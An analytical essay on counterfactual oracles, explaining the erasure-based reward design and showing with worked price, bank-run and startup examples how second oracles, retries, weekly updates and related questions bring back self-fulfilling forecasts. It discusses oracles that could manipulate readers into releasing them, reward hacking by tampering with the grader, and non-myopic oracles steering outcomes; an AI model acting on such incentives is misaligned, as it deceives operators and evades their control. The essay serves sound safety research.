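# Several counterfactual oracles at once: how their answers enter each other's predicted worlds

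## What is a counterfactual oracle, and what does it promise when used alone?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, such as what a price will be or how likely an event is. Restricting a powerful system to answers limits what it can do directly, but it can still steer the world because people act on its answers. A counterfactual oracle is designed to remove the incentive to do this. On rare, randomly chosen occasions, its operators hide the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the oracle earns reward only on those occasions. It therefore does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worked out the design for a single oracle answering a single question. Several oracles, or one oracle that people keep consulting, are harder to handle because people may still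 read other answers while one is hidden.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that forecasts share prices and is trusted by traders. The system forecasts that one company's shares will be worth nothing in a week, the traders react, and the company goes bankrupt. The forecast was exactly right, so a system scored on accuracy gets full reward for it.

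The ruinous forecast can score better than a harmless one, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a forecast of 100 would also have come true on average, with ordinary market noise that has a standard deviation of 20. If the penalty is the squared error, a forecast of 100 has an average penalty of 400. A forecast of zero has no penalty, because shares in a bankrupt company stay at zero. Both forecasts are right for a reader's purposes, but the forecast of zero scores better because its outcome is easier to predict.

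A forecast that comes true when people read it and react to it is self-fulfilling. If f(p) is what happens after someone publishes the forecast p, a self-fulfilling forecast is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p) = p. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, traces the debate about such forecasts to the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, answered the sceptics with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees at least one correct public forecast if people's reactions vary continuously with what they read.

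So a correct forecast usually exists, but there are usually several. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Announcing 10% or 90% would make that forecast correct, and so would announcing 80%, though only precariously. The oracle's choice among these forecasts therefore determines her company's chance of success, which her question left open.

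Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, offer a case with a formula, which makes it possible to check what an accuracy score would reward. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast p of the chance that a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. The actual chance is then

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

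which has self-fulfilling forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Count a run as 1 and no run as 0, and let the penalty be the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The expected penalty works out at 0.09 for a forecast of 10%, 0.24 for 60% and 0.09 again for 90%. The lowest penalty anywhere, 0.054, belongs to a forecast of 100%, which pushes the actual chance up to 94.6%. An oracle that minimised its penalty would announce a certain run on a bank for which 10% would have been a perfectly accurate forecast. It would also be slightly wrong about the run it had caused, and this part is typical: Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-fulfilling.

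### The design, step by step

Armstrong and O'Rourke's answer is to score the forecast only when nobody has seen it. One round goes like this.

1. The operators ask about a quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a share price in three months' time.
2. The oracle produces an answer o.
3. With a small probability ε, an erasure happens. Call this event E. Nobody reads o. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and pays the oracle a score S(F, o).
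4. If no erasure happens, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do they read o.

The reward is R = I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise.

The score S has to be a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. There is a whole family of these. Take any smooth, strictly convex (upward-curving) function g and set

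S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

To see why this works, let μ be the expected value of F. The expected score is g(o) + (μ − o) g′(o), which is the height at μ of the tangent to g at o. A tangent to a convex curve lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact, so the expected score is at most g(μ) and reaches it only when o = μ. Choosing g(o) = o² gives the squared-error score −(F − o)² plus an extra F². Armstrong and O'Rourke drop the F² because the oracle has no influence over it, which is true here but would be false for the trusted share-price forecast, where the oracle's answer changes F.

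Now put the two parts together. Rounds without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is ε times the expected score given E. The factor ε shrinks every possible answer's reward in the same proportion and leaves their ranking alone. Since S is proper, the best answer is

o = E[F | E],

the expected value of F given that an erasure hid the answer. (The E before the bracket denotes an average; the E behind the bar is the erasure.)

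This result depends on the no-influence property, which is the assumption that F does not depend on the oracle's answer once that answer is hidden. Formally, E[F | E, o] = E[F | E] for every answer o the oracle might give. The fixed-point problem then disappears, because E[F | E] is a single number that does not change with the answer. If the assumption fails, the oracle is again like the bank-run forecaster, choosing among answers that each bring about a different world.

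Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the argument to hold even under pessimistic assumptions about the machine, so they model the oracle as an arbitrarily intelligent maximiser with at least one possible output that would manipulate its readers into releasing it. In an erased round, nobody reads that output. In any other round, the oracle's reward is fixed at zero before anyone sees the output, so escaping gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a "twin network", a causal diagram containing one copy of the world in which people read the answer and another in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

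The argument still requires the grading machine to resist manipulation, and it limits what one can ask. For example, an answer about whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if, whenever an erasure happens, somebody tests the treatment and gives the result to the grader. The operators must ensure this happens without a forecast to guide them.

### The experiment with 26 companies

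Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation in which one oracle forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hides the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read the forecast, the profit becomes 70% of that baseline plus 60% of the forecast. For a company with a baseline of 6 and a forecast of 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle is a basic neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learns only from erased episodes.

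Its error in those episodes went to zero. In the episodes where people read the forecast, the error stayed positive. According to the formula, the squared error averaged over the 26 companies should settle at about 19, because a perfectly trained network forecasts the baseline and the actual profit is 1.3 times the baseline.

The counterfactual oracle keeps forecasting 6 for this company, whereas a network repeatedly retrained on the outcomes of forecasts that people had read would forecast higher each time. Its first forecast of 6 would lead to an outcome of 7.8, so it would forecast 7.8 next, which would lead to 8.88, and so on up to 10.5, the only self-fulfilling forecast in this case.

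The simulation is only modest evidence. It makes profits in erased episodes independent of the forecast by construction, the network only had to learn 26 numbers, and nothing in the simulation could have manipulated anyone. But it does clearly show the design's main drawback, which is that the oracle is reliably wrong about the world its readers live in.

Heitzig objects that someone who has read the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, so for any outcome that depends on what people believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". The objection is right about what the number means, and an investor who wants next year's actual profit should not treat 6 as a forecast of it. How much this matters depends on the question. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating forecasts, because a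 good warning leads them to prevent the danger. For that purpose, a forecast of the world without the warning is the right one, and it can serve as a baseline.

### The same design as supervised learning

Much of the reward setup is optional. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) redescribes the design as supervised learning, which fits a model to examples that come with the right answer, or label. Here the label is the true value of F, and "erasure" means that the current episode is randomly selected for training.

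In Dai's restatement, the label must be produced without any causal influence from the oracle's output, so the output stays in protected storage until the error is computed. People may look at the question in the meantime, but not the answer. Training never stops (the "online" part), so that the model can adjust when the world changes.

The random draw serves a separate purpose, which Dai explains using Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Christiano proposes labeling a random subset of the cases a system handles, chosen only after the system has acted. If the system cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and the cases people use, so a system that behaves well in training must also behave well in use. The proposal builds on an idea Christiano called *Human in counterfactual loop*, in which a machine has a very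 small probability of consulting a person before each action, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

Dai at first claimed that supervised training with a simple, secure grader rules out both self-confirming predictions and reward hacking (getting a high score by tampering with the scoring). In the comments, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the error, and that a capable enough system might find a way to interfere with it. Dai later noted a change of position on this point. Dai's restatement is simpler than the original but no more secure, since Armstrong and O'Rourke needed the same assumption about their grader.

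*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related approach. It would train a predictor on a fixed body of data, with no way for the outputs people use to feed back into training. There is no lottery because no live outcome enters the training. The paper gives a formal argument and a list of requirements, but no finished algorithm for preparing the data, which is a central part of the system.

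### Why the reward has to stop at the current question

The derivation maximised the reward from one question, so Armstrong and O'Rourke limit their conclusion to tasks that remain episodic, meaning that the oracle's reward depends only on the current question and later ones do not matter to it.

Without that condition, the zero reward in ordinary rounds no longer removes the incentive to manipulate readers. Suppose an oracle maximises its total score over a year of weekly questions about the same company. It scores nothing directly for a forecast of ruin that traders read in the first week. But if that forecast bankrupts the company, every later forecast of zero is exactly right, including those hidden by an erasure and scored. The oracle can therefore raise its total score by using the answers people read to make later questions easier.

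Whether training produces an episodic oracle depends on the training method. In the discussion under Dai's post, a commenter, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that scrambles all of a model's parameters whenever it fails an episode and leaves them alone whenever it succeeds. Although each decision to scramble depends on a single episode, running the algorithm for long enough produces a model whose behaviour brings about success in every future episode, so the model is not episodic. Ordinary gradient descent adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current episode, which discourages any behaviour that sacrifices present accuracy for later gains. Another participant maintained that most algorithms in use converge, at least roughly, on per-episode reward. The remaining worry was that training might still find a model with longer-range aims, simply because such models are easier to find, and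 nobody in the exchange had a mechanical test for this. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* uses the word "myopia" for an oracle's confinement to the present question, and rates it as quite likely necessary for a safe oracle.

### Two conditions missing from the formula

Even an episodic oracle with an incorruptible grader needs two more things that are missing from the equation for the no-influence property. The event E hides only one answer from one oracle on one occasion. Everything else in the world continues as usual, and E[F | E] averages over all of it.

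One condition, then, is that people read nobody else's forecast of F. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers how to get safe forecasts from large trained models, says explicitly that the counterfactual world should contain no other AI predictors, or that everyone in it should ignore them.

The other condition is that nobody asks again after an erasure. An erasure leaves people without a forecast they presumably had a reason to want, so they would naturally put the question to an oracle a second time. In a single passage, Armstrong and O'Rourke tell them not to.

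## How does a second oracle bring influence back?

Armstrong and O'Rourke's reason for this rule comes down to the difference between two averages. Let o₁ and o₂ be the answers of two oracles to the same question, and let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures that hide them. Suppose E₁ happens and the operators, who now have no forecast, put the question to the second oracle. If the first oracle anticipates this, its best answer is

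o₁ = E[F | E₁],

but the operators wanted

E[F | E₁, E₂].

E[F | E₁] averages over everything that might happen when nobody reads o₁, including people reading o₂ and acting on it. E[F | E₁, E₂] is the baseline forecast, the correct forecast for a world in which nobody reads either answer.

The size of the gap follows from splitting E[F | E₁] into the case where the second answer is also hidden and the case where it isn't:

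E[F | E₁] − E[F | E₁, E₂] = P(not E₂ | E₁) × (E[F | E₁, not E₂] − E[F | E₁, E₂]).

The gap is the probability that people read the other answer, multiplied by how much reading it changes F. If each oracle has an independent 1% chance of erasure, that probability is 99%, so the first oracle's forecast is almost entirely about a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

### Two companies and one market

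In Armstrong and O'Rourke's passage, a single team runs both oracles and can decide not to ask again. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, give an example in which no single team has that choice. OpenAI and DeepMind have each built a counterfactual oracle, and both companies ask about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own forecast, taking into account that people will see the other oracle's. If one oracle would give a forecast that is not self-fulfilling, the other predicts the prices that would result from it, which changes what the first should predict. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only self-fulfilling forecasts can end this process.

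Neither company has broken Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule, since each asked its own oracle once and nobody asked again after an erasure. Each company could also correctly show that its oracle has no incentive to influence the market. Everitt and colleagues' twin-network diagram leads to the same conclusion, because the copy of the world that determines the reward still has no arrow from OpenAI's forecast to the price. There is an arrow from DeepMind's forecast to the price, but the test for an incentive does not cover it.

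### A constructed example with prices

The following example is made up, but it makes the argument exact. Let F be the price of a memory chip in three months' time. Buyers who expect high prices order early and thereby push the price up, so that

F = 100 + 0.5 × (the average of the forecasts that people read),

and F = 100 if they read none. Each forecast has a 1% chance of erasure, independently of the others. The oracles know all this, and each cares only about its score on the current question.

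A single oracle earns a score only when an erasure hides its forecast, leaving people with nothing to read. The price is then 100, so the oracle answers 100. In an ordinary round, people read this answer and the price rises to 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150.

Now add a second, identical oracle. In the rounds that count for oracle 1, nobody reads o₁. In 99% of them people do read o₂, which is then the only forecast in the average, and the price is 100 + 0.5 × o₂. In the remaining 1% they read nothing and the price is 100. The best answer for oracle 1 is therefore

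o₁ = 0.99 × (100 + 0.5 × o₂) + 0.01 × 100 = 100 + 0.495 × o₂.

The same equation holds for oracle 2 with the labels swapped. Since the oracles are identical, they give the same answer o, and

o = 100 + 0.495 × o, so 0.505 × o = 100, so o ≈ 198.02.

For comparison, if nobody ever hid the oracles' answers, a self-fulfilling forecast o would have to satisfy o = 100 + 0.5 × o, which gives o = 200.

With three counterfactual oracles, people in oracle 1's erased world have no forecast only if the other two oracles' answers are also erased, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The equation becomes o = 100 + 0.9999 × 0.5 × o, and the answer is about 199.98.

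| Oracles | Equation for the forecast | Forecast | Price when people read every forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | o = 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Two | o = 100 + 0.99 × 0.5 × o | 198.02 | 199.01 |
| Three | o = 100 + 0.9999 × 0.5 × o | 199.98 | 199.99 |
| Any number, without erasure | o = 100 + 0.5 × o | 200 | 200 |

One extra oracle is enough to move the forecast about 98% of the way from the baseline to the self-fulfilling value.

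The no-influence property still holds here. Suppose oracle 2 stays at 198.02 and oracle 1 answers 150 instead. In the rounds on which oracle 1's score depends, the price is 199.01 with probability 99% and 100 with probability 1%, which averages 198.02. Those figures depend on oracle 2's answer and on the random draw, so they are the same whatever oracle 1 answers. Only oracle 1's penalty changes, rising from an average squared error of about 97 to about 2,400. The condition E[F | E₁, o₁] = E[F | E₁] therefore holds exactly, as it did for the lone oracle, and oracle 1 still does best by reporting E[F | E₁], which is now 198 instead of 100.

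Neither oracle's forecast can affect its own score, but each raises the price that determines the other's score, so the influence is circular. If both began by answering 100, the best reply would be 149.5, the best reply to that would be 174.0, then 186.1, and so on towards 198.02. Each step roughly halves the remaining distance.

The forecast of 198.02 is not exactly self-fulfilling, because the price is 199.01 if people read it from both oracles. Hudson and Treutlein's statement that only self-fulfilling forecasts are stable leaves out the 1% of cases in which an erasure hides the other answer too. The correction is tiny when erasure probabilities are small. For a lone oracle, ε cancels out and the answer is 100 however often erasures happen. With two oracles, ε is the weight on the world the operators wanted to hear about, so rarer erasures make the forecast a worse baseline. At ε = 0.1%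 the answer is 199.8, and even at ε = 50%, which would erase half of the operators' forecasts, it is 133. The quantity that matters is P(E₂ | E₁), the erasure coupling, which a shared random draw could raise without making erasures more frequent.

With two oracles, the operators no longer get the forecast they chose this design for, one free of the effects of forecasting. They wouldn't discover this from an ordinary accuracy check, because the forecasts look better than before. The pair's forecast misses the actual price by about half a percent, whereas the lone oracle predicts 100 and the price turns out to be 150. The pair is therefore more useful to a reader who only wants to know the actual price. Someone persuaded by Heitzig's objection, that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world once people have read it, might also count this as an improvement.

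Hudson and Treutlein also consider oracles that each predict a world in which that oracle does not exist. They expect a similar dynamic, with n oracles going n rounds into the prediction process. In the price example, a single oracle of this kind predicts a world without oracles and answers 100. With two, each predicts a world containing one other oracle, which in turn predicts a world with none and answers 100, so the forecast is 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. With three it is 175, and with four 187.5. The forecasts approach 200 as oracles are added, but it takes seven to pass 198.02, the forecast that two oracles with hidden answers reach. Each imagined world contains one oracle fewer, so the chain of reasoning ends when none are left. With hidden answers the chain has no such end, because an oracle still exists in its own erased world, and the other oracle still forecasts on the assumption that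 people will probably read the first oracle's answer.

### How the other forecast gets in

In the price example, the influence passes through people who buy in the same market. The two oracles exchange nothing, and the two companies need not share any readers. If DeepMind's readers order chips early, the price also rises for OpenAI's readers. Machine-learning researchers call this multi-agent performative prediction, where "performative" means that a prediction changes the data it will be tested against. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of traffic, where the routing recommendations of several navigation apps jointly determine how long a commute takes. If one app kept a recommendation secret, the other apps would still affect the commute time it observed.

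Another oracle can also take the forecast as input. Suppose an erasure hides o₁ from people, but a data feed still delivers it to oracle 2, which republishes it. People then read o₁ as oracle 2's answer, and the price in oracle 1's erased world is 100 + 0.5 × o₁ whenever they see it. This is worse than the price example because oracle 1's answer now affects the outcome used to score it, which breaks the no-influence property. The remedy is to hide the answer from machines as well as people.

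Keeping the answer in secure storage does not help if the other oracle can predict it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* raises this as a more serious problem with asking a model to predict a world in which its output goes unread. The model might predict that other predictors are predicting it and that people will read those predictors' output, so the answer it would have given remains relevant to its accuracy. The two price oracles already do something like this, since each needs an estimate of the other's answer to compute its own. The hidden answer has no causal effect on the world here. If oracle 1 malfunctioned in one erased round and stored the number 7, oracle 2 would still publish 198.02, because it predicts what an oracle of that kind normally answers. Whether oracle 1 would nonetheless treat its answer as having influence depends on how it reasons about systems that predict it, which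 the scoring rule does not determine.

A second oracle can also bring influence back more slowly, through training data, even if the first oracle doesn't anticipate it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the first oracle will give the wrong answer if it anticipates that people will consult the second. A simple system might not anticipate this, but if it is built by machine learning, it still adjusts itself to the outcomes of its erased episodes. If people read other forecasts during those episodes, the outcomes already contain the effects. Wei Dai's post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* asks for labels produced without causal influence from "the Oracle", which rules out influence from only one oracle and still allows another company's oracle to affect every label.

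In a 2019 reply to Dai's description, a forum commenter pointed out that if several groups adopt the design without coordinating their random draws, an erasure hides one oracle's output while the others' outputs stay visible. The commenter argued that the oracles would then learn from each other and eventually make the manipulative predictions that the design was supposed to prevent. Asked for a specific example, the commenter admitted to not having much of a model of manipulative predictions, but gave the example of several groups independently building oracles for the stock market.

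Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation with the 26 companies makes it possible to fill in the example. Their network learned the baseline profits because, in erased episodes, there was no other forecast for investors to read. Suppose a second, identical network publishes forecasts for the same companies, with independent erasures at 1%, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the erased episodes of either network now show a profit of 4.2 + 0.6 × o in 99 cases out of 100 and a profit of 6 in the remaining one. A network that learns the average settles at

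o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6 × o) + 0.01 × 6, so o ≈ 10.39.

The baseline is 6 and the self-fulfilling forecast is 10.5. Neither network contains a model of the other, and the only sign of a problem in their training error would be some noise from the rare episodes in which nobody reads anything.

The commenter's word "manipulative" is too strong for this result. Neither network has an incentive to raise profits or to give a different answer. Both have correctly learned the average of contaminated data, and the danger is that people will mistake 10.39 for the profit the company would have made without any forecasts.

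The contamination can also persist after the second group shuts its oracle down, because the first oracle keeps forecasting 10.39 until new erased episodes correct it. With one question a week and a 1% chance of erasure, a new episode arrives about once every two years. Historical data has a related weakness. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that a model's training data probably includes material influenced by earlier predictive models. The fixed training data that Bengio and colleagues propose would keep a predictor from being rewarded for its effects, but archived prices can still reflect how markets reacted to someone else's forecasts.

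### Is an oracle among many just an ordinary oracle?

Hudson and Treutlein argue from their example that losing a single member makes no significant difference to a collection of oracles, so a counterfactual oracle inside such a collection is "indistinguishable from a non-counterfactual oracle". The price example seems to support this, with 198.02 against 200 for two oracles and 199.98 for three. But its assumptions favour the claim: the oracles answer the same question, readers react strongly, and people who lose one forecast rely entirely on another.

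If the second oracle forecasts something with no bearing on chip prices, the gap is zero and the first oracle answers 100, however many such oracles there are. In models of multi-agent performative prediction, the influence between predictors is a matter of degree. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) gives each pair of predictors a coefficient aᵢⱼ for how much deploying predictor j disturbs predictor i's learning problem, with zero meaning no effect. A survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes a version in which the predictors form a network and only directly connected ones influence each other's data. These models concern ordinary predictors, which learn from outcomes that their own forecasts have affected, but the same method of tracking which predictors influence which works for erased worlds.

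The coefficients can differ by direction, and forecasts can confirm each other only if influence runs both ways. Suppose another oracle forecasts freight rates at 40, each point of its forecast adds 0.1 to the price of chips, and freight rates do not respond to chip forecasts. The chip oracle then answers 100 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 40 = 103.96. This differs from the baseline, but the influence is not circular, because the freight forecast would be 40 whatever the chip oracle's answer was.

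How closely two counterfactual oracles resemble ordinary ones is a poor measure of the damage they do. A better measure is how far their forecast is from the baseline, which grows quickly as reactions get stronger. If the 0.5 in the price formula is changed to 0.1, a lone oracle still answers 100, two counterfactual oracles answer 110.99, and ordinary oracles answer 111.11. The counterfactual pair is even harder to tell apart from ordinary oracles than before, but this hardly matters because all these forecasts are close to the baseline. With 0.9, the answers are 100, 917 and 1,000. The pair is then easy to tell apart from ordinary oracles, but its forecast is about nine times the baseline.

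The assumption doing most of the work is about what people do when a forecast is missing. In the price example they switch to whatever forecast remains, so the surviving oracle inherits the full audience. Suppose instead that each oracle has its own loyal half of the buyers, and that those who find their usual forecast missing do without. Each forecast then moves the price by 0.25 times its value, and the equation for two oracles is

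o = 100 + 0.99 × 0.25 × o, so o ≈ 132.9.

That is about a third of the way from 100 to 200. With ten oracles and ten equal audiences, the answer is 180.3, and it approaches 198.02 as the number of oracles grows without limit. Hudson and Treutlein's claim that a collection barely changes when it loses one member is right for many oracles with small audiences, but for two oracles it holds only if readers switch.

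The oracle with the smaller audience loses more of its guarantee. If oracle 1 has 90% of the buyers and oracle 2 has 10%, solving the two equations together gives about 107.3 for oracle 1 and 147.8 for oracle 2. Oracle 1 keeps most of its guarantee because few buyers have a forecast to read when its own is hidden, whereas most buyers still read oracle 1's forecast when oracle 2's is hidden. A new oracle with few users could therefore follow Armstrong and O'Rourke's procedure perfectly and still produce a badly contaminated baseline from its first day.

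Which kind of reader is more realistic probably depends on the market. Hudson and Treutlein suggest elsewhere in the same work that people deprived of an oracle would face pressure to find another predictor, which favours switching. This seems plausible for something like chip prices, where a missed forecast costs money and alternatives are easy to find. It is less plausible if people discover that a forecast is missing only when it is too late to look for another.

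Ordinary and counterfactual oracles have different incentives even where their forecasts coincide. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) distinguishes two ways for a group of predictors to do well. At a stable point, each model is the best one for the data that all the models together produce, taking those data as given. At an optimal point, each model also accounts for its own effect on the data. An ordinary oracle that maximises its score aims for an optimal point. A counterfactual oracle cannot, however many other oracles there are, because its own effect is missing from every scored round.

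The bank-run case from Oesterheld and colleagues shows how a second oracle can change the answer. A lone oracle whose readers always see its forecast gets its best score by announcing a 100% chance of a run. Suppose two counterfactual oracles both announce 100%, and readers react to one remaining forecast as they would to a single published one. In the world where oracle 1's forecast is erased, people usually still read oracle 2's, and the chance of a run is about 94%. Oracle 1 would therefore score better by answering 94%. Oracle 2 would then do better with an answer nearer 92%, and the two would keep revising downwards until they came close to the self-fulfilling forecast of 90%. The 100% forecast, which was best for an oracle that could manipulate its readers, is therefore not stable for this pair. Forecasts of roughly 90% and roughly 10% are both stable, and the scoring rule doesn't determine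 which one the oracles should give.

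## What happens when an oracle is asked again, or asked many questions in turn?

Even a single team with a single oracle can bring influence back if it breaks Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule against asking again after an erasure. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to ask the same question repeatedly, perhaps in different words, because they will want an answer to every question. In 2019, Stuart Armstrong ran a competition for good questions to put to an oracle. After seeing some of the entries, he had to amend the announcement, *Contest*, to say that the oracle runs only once per episode and that anyone who wanted several oracles on one problem had to justify it.

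Retries change every answer, even though erasures are rare. The oracle fits its answer to what people would do after an erasure, including asking again, and people read that same answer on the 99 occasions in 100 when nothing is erased.

### One retry, two retries, no limit

In the earlier chip market example, the price is 100 plus half of any forecast that people read. Suppose each answer has an independent 1% chance of erasure, and after an erasure the operators immediately ask again, up to some limit. The oracle treats each query as a separate episode, and its successive answers are o₁, o₂ and so on.

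The oracle gives 100 as the last answer the operators can ask for, because if an erasure hides that answer, people have nothing to read and the price is 100.

Any earlier answer oₖ earns a score only in a world where people don't see it and the operators have gone on to ask for oₖ₊₁. With probability 99%, people read oₖ₊₁ and the price is 100 + 0.5 × oₖ₊₁. With probability 1%, an erasure hides that one too. The average price from then on is exactly the quantity that oₖ₊₁ estimated, so it equals oₖ₊₁. Therefore

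oₖ = 0.99 × (100 + 0.5 × oₖ₊₁) + 0.01 × oₖ₊₁ = 99 + 0.505 × oₖ₊₁.

With one retry, the second answer is 100 and the first is 99 + 0.505 × 100 = 149.5. With two retries, the first answer is 99 + 0.505 × 149.5, or about 174.5. With n retries, the first answer is 200 − 100 × 0.505ⁿ, so each extra retry roughly halves its distance from 200.

With unlimited retries there is no last answer to start from. If the oracle gives the same answer o every time, then o = 99 + 0.505 × o, which makes o exactly 200. (Other sequences satisfy the recursion, but in those the answers to later retries grow without bound.) The erasure probability has no effect on this result. Writing it as ε, the condition is

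o = (1 − ε) × (100 + 0.5 × o) + ε × o,

and subtracting ε × o from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε leaves o = 100 + 0.5 × o. Two oracles answering simultaneously stopped at 198.02 because erasures occasionally hid both answers. Here people keep asking until they get an answer, so somebody eventually reads a forecast in every world where the oracle earns a score.

The operators' intentions affect the oracle's answer only through its prediction of what they will do. Suppose they have promised not to ask again, and the oracle assigns a 20% chance to their breaking the promise once. Its answer is then 100 + 0.2 × 49.5 = 109.9. If it assigns a 90% chance to another attempt after every erasure, with no limit on attempts, its answer is about 181.7. For a rule against asking again to work, the oracle must therefore predict, before any erasure occurs, that the operators will follow it.

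Operators can avoid being left without a forecast by lowering the erasure probability instead of retrying. With an erasure probability of 1% and one retry, they get no forecast once in 10,000 rounds. A single asking with an erasure probability of 0.01% fails equally rarely, and the oracle still answers 100, because the erasure probability cancels out when nobody asks the oracle again. The drawback is that an oracle trained on erased episodes would get one of them in every 10,000 askings instead of one in every 100.

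### When asking again does no harm

An online forum user once questioned the rule against asking again. As they understood it, the rule was meant to stop an oracle's prediction of failure from causing you to lose motivation and fail. But suppose you will succeed unless you are told that you will fail. If erasures hide both answers, you succeed, so the second answer is "success". If an erasure hides only the first answer, you read the second answer, "success", and succeed, so the first answer is also "success" and asking twice has changed nothing.

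The argument is correct for this case, and the recursion explains why. With f(p) again as the outcome when people read the forecast p, its general form is

oₖ = (1 − ε) × f(oₖ₊₁) + ε × oₖ₊₁,

and the last answer is the baseline b. If f(b) = b, every earlier answer also equals b. Asking again is harmless when announcing the baseline leaves the outcome at the baseline. In the forum example, an announcement of success does exactly that. In the chip market, announcing 100 produces 150.

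A less all-or-nothing version of the same story doesn't escape. Heitzig gives a formula for the founder whose investors react to forecasts of her startup's success:

f(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

If nobody gets an answer, her chance is 40%. Announcing 40% disappoints people enough to lower her chance to about 31%. With an erasure probability of 1%, the oracle's answer is 40% if nobody asks again, 31% if she can ask again once, 23% with two retries and 17% with three. As the number of retries grows, the answer falls towards 10%, a self-fulfilling forecast. This is the loss of motivation that the forum argument seemed to rule out, and it happens without any oracle in the sequence trying to cause it.

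Self-defeating forecasts go wrong in another way, because a single retry can turn a warning into reassurance. Warnings had seemed the best use for a counterfactual forecast. Suppose a student passes only if she studies, and studies only if she reads that she will fail. The oracle names the likelier result. If she never asks again after an erasure, the answer is "fail", because she doesn't study when the answer is erased. In ordinary rounds she reads "fail", studies and passes. Now suppose she asks once more if the first answer is erased. The second answer is "fail", and she usually reads it, studies and passes. The first answer is therefore "pass", since it predicts what happens if it is erased. In ordinary rounds she reads "pass", doesn't study, and fails. With two retries, the first answer is "fail" again.

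### Weekly updates

Operators can do more damage by asking on a regular schedule than by asking again after an erasure. Suppose they ask about the same future chip price every week, whether or not an erasure hid the previous answer. Buyers act on the latest forecast they have read, and the oracle has information about which of its earlier answers people saw.

With three weekly askings, the oracle's first answer predicts the price in the world where an erasure hides that answer. In the second week of that world, nobody has a forecast yet and one more asking remains, so the oracle answers 149.5, as it did with one retry. People usually read this answer. In the third week the oracle predicts the price if people keep relying on 149.5, and answers 174.75. People usually read that too, and the price ends up at about 187.4. Allowing for the rare further erasures, the average price is 186.9, which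 is the oracle's first answer. The table gives the first answer under both policies.

| Chances to ask | Asking again only after an erasure | Asking every week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 149.5 | 149.5 |
| 3 | 174.5 | 186.9 |
| 4 | 187.1 | 199.0 |
| No limit | 200 | 200 |

A month of weekly updates is enough to remove almost all trace of the baseline from the first answer. The updates don't obviously break the rule against repeating a question after an erasure, since the next update was due anyway.

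These figures assume that buyers react equally strongly to every forecast, which may be optimistic for a system that people consult often. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choices. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and always two for others. Participants adapted their behaviour, which changed how accurate these fixed predictions were. The experiment didn't involve markets or public forecasts, but it suggests that a record of apparent success could make readers respond more strongly to forecasts. If the 0.5 in the price formula rose to 0.6, the self-fulfilling price would rise from 200 to 250.

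### Rephrased and related questions

A ban on repeating the question word for word would achieve little. Suppose an erasure hides the chip forecast, someone then asks what a laptop will cost, and everybody knows that a laptop costs 300 plus the price of two chips. The oracle answers 500, and buyers work out that chips will cost 100. If they react to this as they would to a chip forecast, the oracle's answer to the original chip question is 149.5, the same as if the operators had asked about chips again. If they give the inference only half the weight, that answer is 124.75.

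Hudson and Treutlein treat repeated questions as a special case of this problem. Answers to different questions can be logically connected, so the other answers can reveal information about a hidden forecast and contaminate the outcomes on which the oracle trains. To prevent this, the operators would have to know which questions are related, but users often consult a capable oracle because they don't know how one quantity bears on another.

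The leak is worse if the oracle can read its own stored answers. If it checks the laptop forecast against the hidden chip forecast to keep the two consistent, it breaks the no-influence property, just as a data feed to a second oracle would. So if an oracle shouldn't be asked twice, it also shouldn't have access to its previous answers.

Armstrong and O'Rourke do allow several questions at once, provided that one erasure covers them all. The reward then adds up the separate scores:

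R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(Fₘ, oₘ)).

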